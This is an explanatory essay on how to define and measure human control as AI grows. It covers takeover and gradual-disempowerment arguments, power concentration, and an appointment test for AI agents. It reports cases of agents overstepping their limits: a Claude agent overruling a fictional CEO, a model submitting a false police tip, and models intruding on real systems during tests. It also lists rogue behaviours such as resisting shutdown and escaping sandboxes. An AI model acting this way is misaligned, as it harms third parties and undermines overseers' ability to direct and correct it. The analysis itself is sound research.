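# How to define and measure human control over power and resources as AI capability grows

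## What it means for humans to control the future

Human control over the future is the ability of humans to set goals for how things go and reliably achieve them, with or without help from artificial intelligence (AI). For most of history nobody needed a test for it, because humans did the planning, work, accounting and fighting, even though droughts and plagues often ruined their plans. AI systems now do a growing share of that work and make some of the decisions, so researchers in computer science, philosophy and economics have begun to ask how people could tell whether they are still in control.

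The usual term for this worry in public debate is "loss of control". It can mean that people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop a particular AI system, or that they lose their influence over how the world goes. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers often imply that the first loss leads to the second without explaining how, and that many never define control.

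### Power, AI agents and delegation

Power means whatever helps a wide range of agents pursue a wide range of goals. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, takes this definition from Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the risk of power-seeking AI. Money is power in this sense because it helps with almost any plan. So are force, computing hardware and legal authority. Having power does not guarantee achieving a goal. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who goes hungry after a great harvest because they cannot cook.

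Bales separates two notions that the everyday word "power" covers. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by it, but people can gain power-to together. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and so do her patients. A rise in the power of AI systems therefore does not by itself show that humans have lost power. They may have, since easily acquired stocks of land or minerals are limited, so an assessor has to check. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. This definition covers both notions and is closer to control than Carlsmith's,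 because it concerns outcomes rather than means.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little supervision. It need not be conscious. Chin and colleagues treat a corporation as wanting profit in a purely functional sense, and they do the same for any AI system whose behaviour is goal-directed enough. The scope of the goal matters much more than consciousness. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that aims to give advice within the next minute on a single trade with one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first has little use for the world's resources, while the second has a use for all of them.

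To delegate is to hand over a task along with some freedom in how to do it. A delivery company sets its drivers' routes and schedules, but it influences how they steer the truck or lift out each parcel only indirectly, through rules, pay and bonuses. The company gives up control of these details and keeps control of what it cares about, whether the parcels arrive on time. People do the same when they delegate work to an AI agent. The delegation counts as an appointment when humans decide, free of manipulation and coercion, to let an AI agent hold a stated power on their behalf. Power-seeking by an AI system that neither its user nor its designer intended counts as rogue behaviour.

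People can lose control of an AI system without humanity losing control of its future. In one of the cases Chin and colleagues collect, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot issued discounts that company policy ruled out. The airline lost some control of its pricing because it failed to control the chatbot, but this did not affect humanity's ability to shape its future.

The reverse case is still hypothetical. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI systems had a far better business strategy. The systems never disobey, and the board could presumably switch off any that it owns, but it has very little say in where the company goes. If most boards and ministries were in that position, people would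 not control the future even though their AI systems obeyed them.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. The definition excludes traveling faster than light, which is not plausibly attainable, and winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating. Wanting the sun to rise tomorrow does not give anyone control of the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever people do.

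They also write the definition as a function. Let g be a goal and s a system, meaning whatever someone uses to reach the goal, such as a heater, a workforce or a government department. Then f(g, s) = yes if g is plausible and s can reliably bring it about, meaning that s has a high chance of success on each occasion but may sometimes fail. Someone is in control of a particular goal g if some system s within reach gives f(g, s) = yes. Someone is in control without qualification if every pair of goal and system they actually choose gives yes.

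The definition leaves open how high the chance must be. An engineer can ask for equipment that runs within its limits 95% of the time, but no one has set such a figure for humanity's larger aims. An assessor therefore has to state one, or at least state what would count as falling short.

The unqualified definition has a further problem. People who had learned to want only what they could still get would meet it, because they would choose only achievable goals. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some domain as a loss of control. But to the people themselves, having fewer goals can look much like having their goals satisfied. The assessor therefore needs an outside comparison with what people could have set out to do and achieved. A feasible baseline, the most control that humans could in fact have kept, provides that comparison.

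On this account, being in control has four requirements. The first is the ability to set and reset goals. A job applicant whose applications fail can send more of them, or can drop the search and retire early. Goals form a hierarchy in which operational steps serve tactical goals and tactical goals serve strategic ones, with broad ideals at the top. Someone who can pursue a goal very efficiently but cannot abandon it when it stops making sense has lost some control.

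The second requirement is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and reads again. Humanity has occasionally done something similar, as when people detected that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. The layer has been recovering gradually. AI systems can enter the loop at any point. Chin and colleagues urge particular caution about war because AI systems can expand what armies are able to do, as earlier weapons did, and also help decide what armies do.

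The third requirement is that the loop's responses be varied and strong enough to counter whatever disturbs the plan (cyberneticians call this the law of requisite variety). A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails this requirement, and so does one whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Capacity that the system never uses does not count. This requirement explains how people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. AI-generated fake evidence can swamp a court, and fake submissions can swamp a scientific journal, until the people in charge can no longer keep up, even though no AI runs either institution.

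The fourth is that the goals of the parts line up well enough with the goals of the whole. The delivery company needs drivers who aim to arrive on time. Whether a driver also wants to learn the guitar doesn't matter, because that goal doesn't affect deliveries. Alignment often conflicts with variety. A driver with wide discretion can find a way around a closed road but can also find more ways to work against the company, and tight rules reduce both abilities. People who delegate to an AI agent face the same tradeoff. A tightly restricted agent is easier to direct but less able to handle surprises, which is much of what people want an agent for.

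Control also comes in levels. Someone can be in control of a goal g but not of one of its sub-goals, or the other way round. The delivery company, for example, has no control over how its driver takes a corner, and does not need any. People can therefore fail to direct AI systems in many small ways and still have secure control of the larger goals, while success in directing them on small tasks does not establish that control.

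Control is also relative to who holds it. When voters remove a government from office, they exercise their control, and the government loses control of its most important goal. Chin and colleagues point out that missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections are all losses of control in this sense, but they care more about whether a failure is recoverable.

Some social theorists would reject any attempt to define and measure human control. Chin and colleagues discuss a recent version of this objection by Watson and Brezovec, who argue that nobody can command a political system or a public debate from outside, and that people can only perturb it and watch what it does. Chin and colleagues reply that the recommended alternative, observing how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, is already a form of control as they define it. This seems right as far as it goes, since an assessor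 needs only a difference of degree between being able to steer and not being able to. But the sceptics have a point about the starting position, because humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing with and imitating each other. Any claim that humanity has lost control therefore has to compare the control it has now with the rather modest amount it had before.

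### Three forms of disempowerment

People who lose power do not all lose the same thing. Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, each with its own signs.

Domination is subjection to illegitimate power-over. An AI system that forced people to work for its goals, or forcibly stopped them from building a rival system, would dominate them. Legitimate power is different. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does not disempower them, because they consent and the decisions are for their benefit. Philosophers disagree about the cases in between. If an AI system pays people well for labour that serves its own ends, some would call this domination because the system does not use its power for the workers' sake, while others would not, because the workers still benefit. Philosophers also disagree about unused power. On a view that follows the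 philosopher Philip Pettit, a party that could control others at will already dominates them, even if it never does so. Bales thinks that on this view highly capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would plausibly dominate humans whatever they did, and he concentrates on domination that AI systems actively exercise. An assessor also has to decide whether to count unused power, because measuring what AI systems could do to people will give a different result from recording what they have done.

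Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming social ties and doing meaningful things. If AI systems bought or seized most of the land, energy and raw materials, people could become unable to live decently even if no one gave them orders and no AI system targeted them.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the shape of civilisation as a whole. In Bales's example, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The humans may be free and rich, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens. Bales admits that some readers will not want to call this disempowerment, and he leaves the matter partly open because the label is hard to separate from the question of whether the outcome is bad.

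The example shows that statistics on human welfare cannot settle whether humans are in control, because health, income and personal freedom could all rise while humans were being completely disenfranchised. Finding that humans have lost control also does not settle whether things have gone badly. A cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it, and 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of disempowerment look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them. Whether people should mind is a separate question from who is in control, and they can debate it better once they know who is.

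### Whose control

"Humans control the future" can mean three very different things: that every person has a real share in steering it, that most people do, or that at least one person does.

The claim that every person controls the future has never been true, because people's goals conflict and many have always lived under rulers or employers they could not influence. Every society on record would fail this standard, so it cannot identify what AI changes. The claim that at least one human controls the future is very easy to satisfy. In Bales's sense, humanity is disenfranchised only if even this weakest claim is false, so that neither democratic consultation nor the whims of a single human dictator shape the course of civilisation. Humanity would therefore not be disenfranchised in this sense if one dictator still shaped it.

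Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A case must meet all three parts of this definition.

The first part is acquisition. A small group might gain its lead by having better AI models than anyone else, by controlling hardware, or by combining AI with an advantage it already holds, such as a government's security services. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The second part is actual disempowerment of the majority, whether political, economic, military or through control of what people know and believe. This is separate from acquisition because a group can hold power without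 using it against people. The third part, entrenchment, separates the extreme case from existing monopolies and repressive regimes.

AI makes the largest difference to entrenchment. A head of state has always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might stage a coup. Loyal AI systems could do their work and could not be expected to defect. Ordinary people have also had leverage through their labour, spending and military service, and automation weakens each of these. Many tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, but a tyranny run by AI systems might continue if those systems preserve the ruler's values.

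If a single ruler had AI systems that carried out every instruction exactly, the ruler would have perfect control over them and could use them to achieve goals a human had set. It would be true that humans were in control, even though several billion people were powerless. An assessor who asked only whether humans or machines held the power would find no problem.

The claim about most people seems the best default because it is closest to what people fear when they fear losing the future. The weakest claim is still worth reporting separately. A world where a few people hold power and a world where no human does are both bad for the majority, but they come about in different ways and call for different remedies. Better control of AI systems makes little sense as a remedy for concentrated power, since the ruler in the example already has it.

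### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Most discussion of catastrophic loss of control has focused on a sudden event. In the usual argument, which Bales reconstructs, some AI systems come to pursue goals, and many of these seek power because it helps with almost any goal. They may well succeed, since they are numerous, more capable than humans in many fields, and already deployed in armies and markets. Nobody has solved the technical problem of giving them goals that respect human wellbeing, so people cannot count on them to use that power kindly.

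Bales accepts parts of this but doubts the conclusion in its strongest form. Radical disempowerment becomes likely mainly if AI systems have open-ended goals, and whether they will is an unsettled empirical question. The route through domination also requires AI systems to fall within a narrow range of ability, strong enough to overpower people but not so strong that they have nothing to gain from human labour or to lose from human resistance. Systems far beyond that range would have little reason to control anyone, although they might still take the resources people live on. Trade may also serve an AI system better than force, as it often does between nations, because force invites retaliation.

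Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of the future without any seizure of power. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps. This could happen without any AI system plotting against humans or even disobeying them.

They begin by observing that the large systems people live in serve human wishes fairly well, though they do not claim that these systems are just or satisfy everyone. The economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of economic output, and the share that pays for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

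Both explicit and implicit causes keep the economy, state and culture serving people. The explicit ones include voting, strikes, boycotts and consumer choices. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit ones matter more. These systems serve people partly because they cannot run without human participation. For example, someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because the buyer earns money by doing work that somebody needs.

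States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. That dependence has given rulers reasons to educate their populations and extend political rights, and even a totalitarian government needs police who will follow its orders. Culture depends on people less obviously, because ideas and customs spread through human minds. A set of beliefs that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with it, which has crudely limited how harmful a culture can become. Nobody has ever seen these systems run without human participation, so it is easy to overlook how their dependence on people shapes them.

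Earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, but AI may do the complex work as well. If it does, a firm that keeps humans in every decision loses to one that does not, and a state that relies on human soldiers and administrators worries about rivals that no longer do. 80,000 Hours adds that the first to adopt AI do not feel disempowered, because they are winning, and their competitors copy them. With each replacement, the economy, the state and the culture need people a little less. Wages, taxes and military service then give people less bargaining power. Explicit mechanisms of control also weaken, since a strike puts no pressure on anyone when nobody needs the workers.

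These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans have. Problems in one system also spread to the others. Suppose wages collapse and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. This replaces citizens' lost wages but shifts leverage to the state, because citizens now depend on it for income while it no longer depends on them for revenue.

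In the last step, people become unable to command resources or influence events in any way that matters, and in the worst case they cannot sustain themselves. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen even when each AI system follows the goals its owners gave it.

The steps are not equally well supported. The step about the state has historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly on how the need for taxes and soldiers pushed rulers towards more responsive government. They also point to "rentier states", which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to citizens whose taxes they do not need. The evidence on culture is thinner. Their main example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It became famous online, entered the training data of later models and proved easy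 to reproduce in them. This suggests that a cultural pattern can thrive because machines copy it easily, but they say the harm was small.

The argument fails at its third step if explicit mechanisms such as elections and property rights can, on their own, keep a state and an economy serving people who contribute nothing to either. History offers little guidance, because these mechanisms have always operated where states and economies needed people's contributions. 80,000 Hours lists other doubts: capable AI systems might help people see the problem and fix it, a partial loss of influence might fall well short of catastrophe, and a future in which humans matter less might be about as good. The first of these is the most serious. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition limits such help, since good advice does little for an actor who will lose by following it alone, but they also propose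 AI delegates that would represent people's interests. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is, which fairly reflects the evidence. The argument matters for assessment even if it is only possible, because a search for disobedient AI systems would not detect the loss of control it describes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues divide the outcomes by how bad they are for people. In relative disempowerment, humans keep or increase what they have, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they lose things they need.

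In the relative version of the economic story, labour's share of income gradually falls towards zero while people live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income. Output grows fast, but a growing share of it goes to activities that AI systems direct and that have nothing to do with human wants. The usual economic statistics look excellent throughout. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich. Some goods, such as entertainment, might stay cheap while food and housing became unaffordable.

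Human control of a state could also decline in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, elections continue, crime falls and services improve, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and votes have less and less effect. If the decline continues to the absolute case, people live under rules they cannot understand without an AI system's help, and the government treats human participation as a source of error or a security risk. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative case to Indigenous peoples in North America today. Many Indigenous artists produce more ambitious work and reach more people than before, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute case, people can neither follow nor benefit from the culture, or it exploits their weaknesses for ends that are not theirs.

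Absolute and relative disempowerment correspond roughly to Bales's terms. Absolute disempowerment involves incapacitation, while relative disempowerment, carried far enough, is a comfortable form of disenfranchisement. An assessor can detect absolute losses by looking at what people can afford and do, but can detect relative losses only by knowing the human share, which is the fraction of total power, or of one resource, that humans hold. Even then, a smaller share does not always mean less control. A person whose income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold has a smaller share but more options than before. Whether that person has less control depends on whether their goals are private, such as owning a good house, or concern the direction of society as a whole.

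An assessor first checks whether humans chose to appoint the AI agents that hold power, a test based on Carlsmith's definition of loss of control. The assessor then checks whether humans could feasibly have kept full control, and finally whether they keep a stable share of power and resources over time, including flexible influence, which its holder can decide how to use later. After these tests, the assessor counts who holds wealth, income, computing power and force, and measures who decides when people and AI systems make decisions together. The assessor also uses formulas to calculate how much people can still bring about, and runs trials of human review and of taking power back.

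## Checking whether humans chose to appoint the AI agents

Humans can keep control even when AI agents hold a great deal of power, provided that humans appointed those agents. For example, a city council that puts an AI agent in charge of its traffic lights has chosen who decides when each light changes, even though it no longer makes those decisions itself. An assessor therefore starts by finding out how each AI agent got its power.

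### Rogue power and everything else

The test is based on a definition in Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, which first lists ways an AI system might gain or keep power. It might resist correction or shutdown, lie about its motives or abilities, interfere with its own training, escape from a secure computer environment, take resources without authorisation, manipulate its users, or help other AI systems do these things. Carlsmith says a system has "gone rogue" when it behaves this way and nobody intended it to. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue behaviour becomes so widespread, and humans and better-behaved AI systems fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AI systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up powerless or dead.

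This can happen without a coordinated plan. Carlsmith avoids the term "AI takeover" because it suggests one coordinated effort, whereas many AI systems with different aims could go rogue separately and keep competing and trading with each other. He points out that humans became the dominant species without any group of humans planning it.

Humans appoint AI agents only if they transfer power voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, and such a transfer is not a loss of control on Carlsmith's definition. He distinguishes power held by rogue AI systems from all other power, including power held by AI systems that are neither rogue nor under human control, such as law-abiding AI citizens. Suppose someone could measure power as a total of 1, made up of a part h that humans hold, a part a that AI agents hold by appointment, and a part r that rogue AI systems hold, so that h + a + r = 1. Someone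 asking whether humans or machines are in charge would compare h with a + r, whereas Carlsmith compares r with h + a. If h = 0.1, a = 0.9 and r = 0, machines hold nearly all the power, but humans have not lost control in his sense. If h = 0.6, a = 0.1 and r = 0.3, humans hold most of the power but have still lost control of a large part of the world.

He draws the line there because discussions of AI safety have often conflated the problem of stopping AI systems from seeking power in ways nobody intended with the question of whether things go well once AI systems hold power that people meant them to have. He accepts that a voluntary handover can turn out badly, but he thinks that is a different kind of failure.

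Two official definitions of loss of control, unlike Carlsmith's, make no exception for power that people gave away. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the International AI Safety Report refers to AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If a parliament freely and permanently handed its budget to an AI system that nobody could correct afterwards, control would be lost under both official definitions but not under Carlsmith's. An assessor therefore has to state which definition a verdict relies on.

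### Why granted power matters later

Carlsmith places loss-of-control scenarios on a spectrum, according to how much of the rogue AI systems' power humans gave them voluntarily and how much the systems seized. At one end, a laboratory keeps an AI system in a high-security environment and uses it only for safety tests, but it escapes and gains power anyway. At the other end, people have voluntarily handed AI systems nearly all of civilisation's key functions, including companies, governments, courts and armies, and perhaps legal rights as well. The systems go rogue only after this, and nobody can stop them.

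Power that humans grant to AI systems makes later rogue behaviour more effective. An AI system can sabotage a laboratory's computer security much more easily if AI systems already do most of the security work, and AI systems that run the police can coerce people more easily. In the bookkeeping above, when an appointed agent goes rogue, its whole holding moves from a to r at once, before it has seized anything. People may also have lost the skills and staff they would need to do the work themselves.

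A world can pass the appointment test one day and fail it badly the next, with almost no change in who holds what. How much the AI agents hold, *a*, therefore belongs in any report, even if all of it is properly authorised, because it is the most that people could lose through betrayal alone.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a dictator hands command of the army to an AI general, which then invades a neighbouring country. Carlsmith says this is not necessarily rogue behaviour, since the dictator may have intended it. The general does go rogue if it ignores the dictator's orders or refuses to hand back the army. Carlsmith also says that an AI system built by a doomsday cult to destroy the world is not necessarily rogue, because it is doing what its makers wanted.

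A test for rogue AI does not measure whether something terrible has happened, and it also misses some cases in which humans never validly appointed the system. Rogue behaviour must be unintended by both the user and the designer, so an AI system would not count as rogue if its manufacturer had secretly designed it to favour the manufacturer over the government that bought it. The government, however, never agreed to let the system hold power on the manufacturer's behalf, so it made no valid appointment. The appointment test is stricter than a search for rogue AI and needs to be, because a small group could gain a great deal through hidden loyalties.

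An AI agent that overrides the people it works for exceeds its appointment, even if its motives are good. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation, published by Claude's developer Anthropic, in which a Claude agent overruled a fictional version of the company's chief executive on apparently ethical grounds. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, still called it "clearly an example of AI out of control", and asked who could be sure that later systems would act on ethical motives. Carlsmith allows that an AI system might sometimes be justified in going rogue. He and Lynch can both be right, because an agent may do good by exceeding its appointment.

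The second hard case concerns written instructions that apply to a situation nobody foresaw. Carlsmith imagines an AI company whose specification, the document that sets out how its model should behave, implies when taken literally that the model should lie about its own safety if it believes a terrorist is questioning it. The specification's writers never thought about terrorists. Their intent may be as hard to determine as the American founders' intent about a technology they never imagined. Carlsmith therefore asks whether the writers would have strongly rejected the behaviour after a little reflection. They obviously would have rejected it if the document, taken literally, implied that the model should kill everyone.

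Anthropic ran into a small version of this in 2026. It had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, included a police tip form, and the model used it to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to the company's report, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes, the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Carlsmith's question is easy to answer here, since nobody who wrote those instructions would have approved a false murder tip. The model exceeded its appointment even if it broke no listed rule, but it doesn't seem to have been seeking power, so it probably wasn't rogue in the full sense.

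If an AI system convinces a company's board to put it in charge, the decision counts as an appointment if the system persuaded the board, but not if it manipulated the board. Carlsmith admits that this line is hard to draw and suggests concentrating on flagrant cases, partly because borderline manipulation tends to have less of what makes manipulation bad. But he adds that some borderline cases might have enormous stakes, and that for those people need either to decide in advance what counts as manipulation or to build AI systems that can extend the concept as people would on reflection.

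The qualification matters more than he suggests, because an AI system's advice is likely to have the most influence on the largest appointments. An assessor can still examine the circumstances without settling the concept. It counts against an appointment if the board relied on false statements from the system, had no other source of advice, or had to decide before anyone could check the advice. The appointment is much more credible as the board's own choice if the board heard the opposing case from people with no stake in the system, even if the system's arguments persuaded it.

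The last hard case is partial loss, in which rogue AI systems end up controlling only a fraction of civilisation. Carlsmith does not call this a full loss of control, but says that his discussion of preventing rogue behaviour applies to the part that is lost. A yes-or-no verdict would hide partial loss, so an assessor should report an estimate of r and say what it consists of. A rogue system that holds 2% of the world's wealth is a different problem from one that also holds all of one country's nuclear weapons.

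### What a real appointment requires

Political philosophers have asked for centuries when one party acts on behalf of another. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguishes the actor, who speaks or acts for someone, from the author, who grants the actor authority and owns what the actor does under it. An agreement that the actor makes within that authority binds the author as if the author had made it, but an agreement that goes beyond it does not. People can also authorise an actor without limit, and they then own everything the actor does.

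Hobbes and Carlsmith differ on coercion. Hobbes holds that a promise made out of fear can be valid, so a conquered people who submit to save their lives have authorised their conqueror. On that view, humanity would have appointed an AI system that frightened it into surrendering. Carlsmith rightly excludes coercion, because otherwise any conquest that ended in surrender would pass the test.

Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), objects that Hobbes considers only how representation begins. A rival account covers only how it ends, when the representative has to answer for what was done. Neither explains much about what happens in between. For Pitkin, representing people means acting in their interests and being responsive to them, and they must remain capable of acting and judging for themselves. If they don't, the representative is merely looking after them. An AI agent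 could be kind and properly authorised, and still stop representing people who no longer understood enough to object.

These accounts, together with Carlsmith's definition, suggest six questions about any appointment.

1. Who had the authority to make it? People can hand over only what is theirs to give. A hospital board can let an AI agent allocate the hospital's beds but not the city's ambulances. The dictator in Carlsmith's example may have appointed the AI general, but whether the dictator had any right to the army is a further question, and the country's people certainly did not make the appointment.

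2. What did they know? They needed to know roughly what the agent could do, how it had failed before, and what it could reach. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that the technology reviewer Matt Robb found that Meta's Muse agent had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address. He had chosen "Always" in a permission setting and thought that the agent would still ask him about offers. Meta said that it had not breached its privacy controls and would make the prompt clearer. The record showed permission, but Robb had not understood what he was permitting.

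3. What scope did they state? A usable scope says which actions and resources it covers and what the agent must do when something is not on the list. The instructions in the Philadelphia case listed forbidden acts, which in effect left everything else open. An instruction to stop and ask about anything unlisted would have covered the tip form, at some cost in speed.

4. When does it end? An appointment that lapses on a fixed date forces someone to decide again, with more experience of the agent. It also gives a say to people who were children, or not yet born, when the agent took office.

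5. Can people revoke it? Someone must have the right to take the power back and a way of doing so that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A right that exists on paper is weak evidence until somebody has tried to use it.

6. Could they have refused? David Hume made the point in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), with a man whom others carry aboard a ship while he sleeps. Nobody can say that he consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Whether refusal was possible in practice takes a separate inquiry into what else people could have done.

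If people lacked authority, adequate knowledge or the possibility of refusal, they never appointed the agent. If the scope is missing or vague, the appointment is valid but nobody can check its limits. The lack of an end date or a means of revocation is the most awkward defect, because people can freely choose an irrevocable appointment. Hobbes thought that subjects who had authorised a sovereign could not withdraw. Under Carlsmith's definition, an AI general that refuses to return the army is rogue, but if the dictator had knowingly made the grant permanent, the same refusal would be what the dictator intended and would no longer count as misconduct. Chin and colleagues treat the ability to reset one's goals as part of control, so by their standard people who make an irrevocable grant have used their control to give it up. An assessor should record both that the grant was chosen and that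 control in that area has ended.

### Agents that exceeded their scope

Laboratories appoint AI agents to small tasks every day in tests, and in 2026 several of these appointments went wrong. In July, Anthropic published a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models reached the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises with fictional targets. In one exercise, Claude played an employee of a made-up company and was supposed to attack that company's internal systems.

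The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the people running the tests told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had in fact connected the models to the internet. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that Anthropic later found that its models had, to varying degrees, discounted or misread evidence that they were on the live internet, and had been willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete a task. The testers made a serious mistake, but it is a much weaker excuse for the models' behavior because the models had evidence that what they had been told was wrong.

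These runs also fail on authority, whatever the models believed. Anthropic could appoint an agent to attack systems that it or its partners had set up for the purpose, but it could not authorise an attack on anyone else's systems. Its instructions therefore could not have made the real intrusions part of a valid appointment. The affected organisations had not been asked, so Hobbes would say that nobody with the right to give permission had given it.

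Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure is a minimum, because the first review missed a set of test sessions, and a fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. Mint also reports that by May 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, had listed 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. None of this is close to loss of control in Carlsmith's sense. The delays are more worrying than the numbers. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* says Anthropic discovered the incidents that included the July police tip in late September. People can't revoke an appointment over a breach they haven't noticed, so the test needs records of what agents did as well as what they were told.

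### When nobody chose the total

The strongest objection to the test is that every handover could pass all six questions and together they could still lead to an outcome nobody chose. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment to happen this way, as each party voluntarily hands over control to keep up with its rivals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure and strong trust in AI systems, though Carlsmith would not count it as loss of control.

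A model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, shows how such a result can come about among people who see it coming. Several identical firms each decide how much of their work to hand to AI. Each automated task saves a firm an amount s. It also puts a worker out of a job, and because that worker then spends less, the firms together lose sales worth ℓ. They all sell at the same price, so the loss spreads evenly over N firms and the firm that automated bears only ℓ/N of it. If every task is equally easy to automate, firm i earns

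profit of firm i = Π₀ + L × [αᵢ × (s − ℓ/N) − (ℓ/N) × (sum of α over its rivals)]

where Π₀ is the profit when nobody automates, L is the number of tasks per firm, and α is the share of tasks a firm automates. Take two firms with one task each, and let s = 3, ℓ = 4 and Π₀ = 10. These numbers are only illustrative. The table gives firm A's profit first and firm B's second.

| | B keeps its worker | B automates |
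|---|---|---|
| A keeps its worker | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| A automates | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by automating, because it saves 3 and its share of the lost sales is 2. The same is true for B, so both automate and each earns 9 instead of the 10 it earned before. The workers also lose their wages. More competition strengthens the incentive to automate. With ten firms, each gains 2.6 by automating, but each still earns only 9 when all of them do.

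A mutual promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would do better by breaking it. Two states deciding whether to let AI agents command their forces could face the same incentives, if delegating gives an advantage to a state that does it alone but leaves both less safe when both do it. Each government could validly appoint its agents, with full knowledge and a clear scope, and both would still regret the outcome.

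The trap takes the pure form shown in the table only if the lost sales exceed the saving. In one of the examples that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and they recover 30% of any wages they lose. The saving is then 70% of the wage and the lost sales are 35%, so the firms would gain by all automating if automation were frictionless. The model's more general result is weaker. When some tasks are harder to automate than others, competitive firms in this example automate at twice the rate that would be best for them jointly. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the firms would automate too little. The model is also about jobs, and a firm can automate much of its work while humans still make its important decisions.

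Delegation can make cooperation easier. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people cooperated more when they delegated their moves in group dilemmas to autonomous but constrained agents. The agents seem to have worked as a commitment, since people could not change course mid-game in response to others' moves. But people in those experiments could choose an agent that cooperated, whereas in the two-firm table delegating is itself the uncooperative move, even if the agent is better behaved.

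The best reply to the objection is that people can choose collectively as well as individually. Hobbes thought people needed a common authority because promises that nobody enforces are only words. In the two-firm case, a legislature could tax each automated task at 2, the part of the lost sales that falls on the rival. Automating alone would then bring in 9 instead of 11, and automating alongside the rival would bring in 7 instead of 9. Whatever its rival did, each firm would do better by keeping its worker. A tax on profits would not have this effect, because it shrinks every number in the table by the same proportion. Neither would a basic income that everyone receives. The collective choice has to target the handover itself. For decisions rather than jobs, the equivalent would be a law that reserves certain decisions for humans, or a treaty between states that does the same.

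Mowshowitz doubts that collective limits on AI use can work, because limiting its use everywhere would take far more coordination than pausing its development, which people have already found very hard. He adds that AI systems could recruit humans as fronts, that human overseers would know they could not judge the decisions they were approving, and that companies enriched by AI could spend money to influence the law. These are good reasons to expect that collective limits would not fully hold, but a society that debated such limits and rejected them could still have made a choice.

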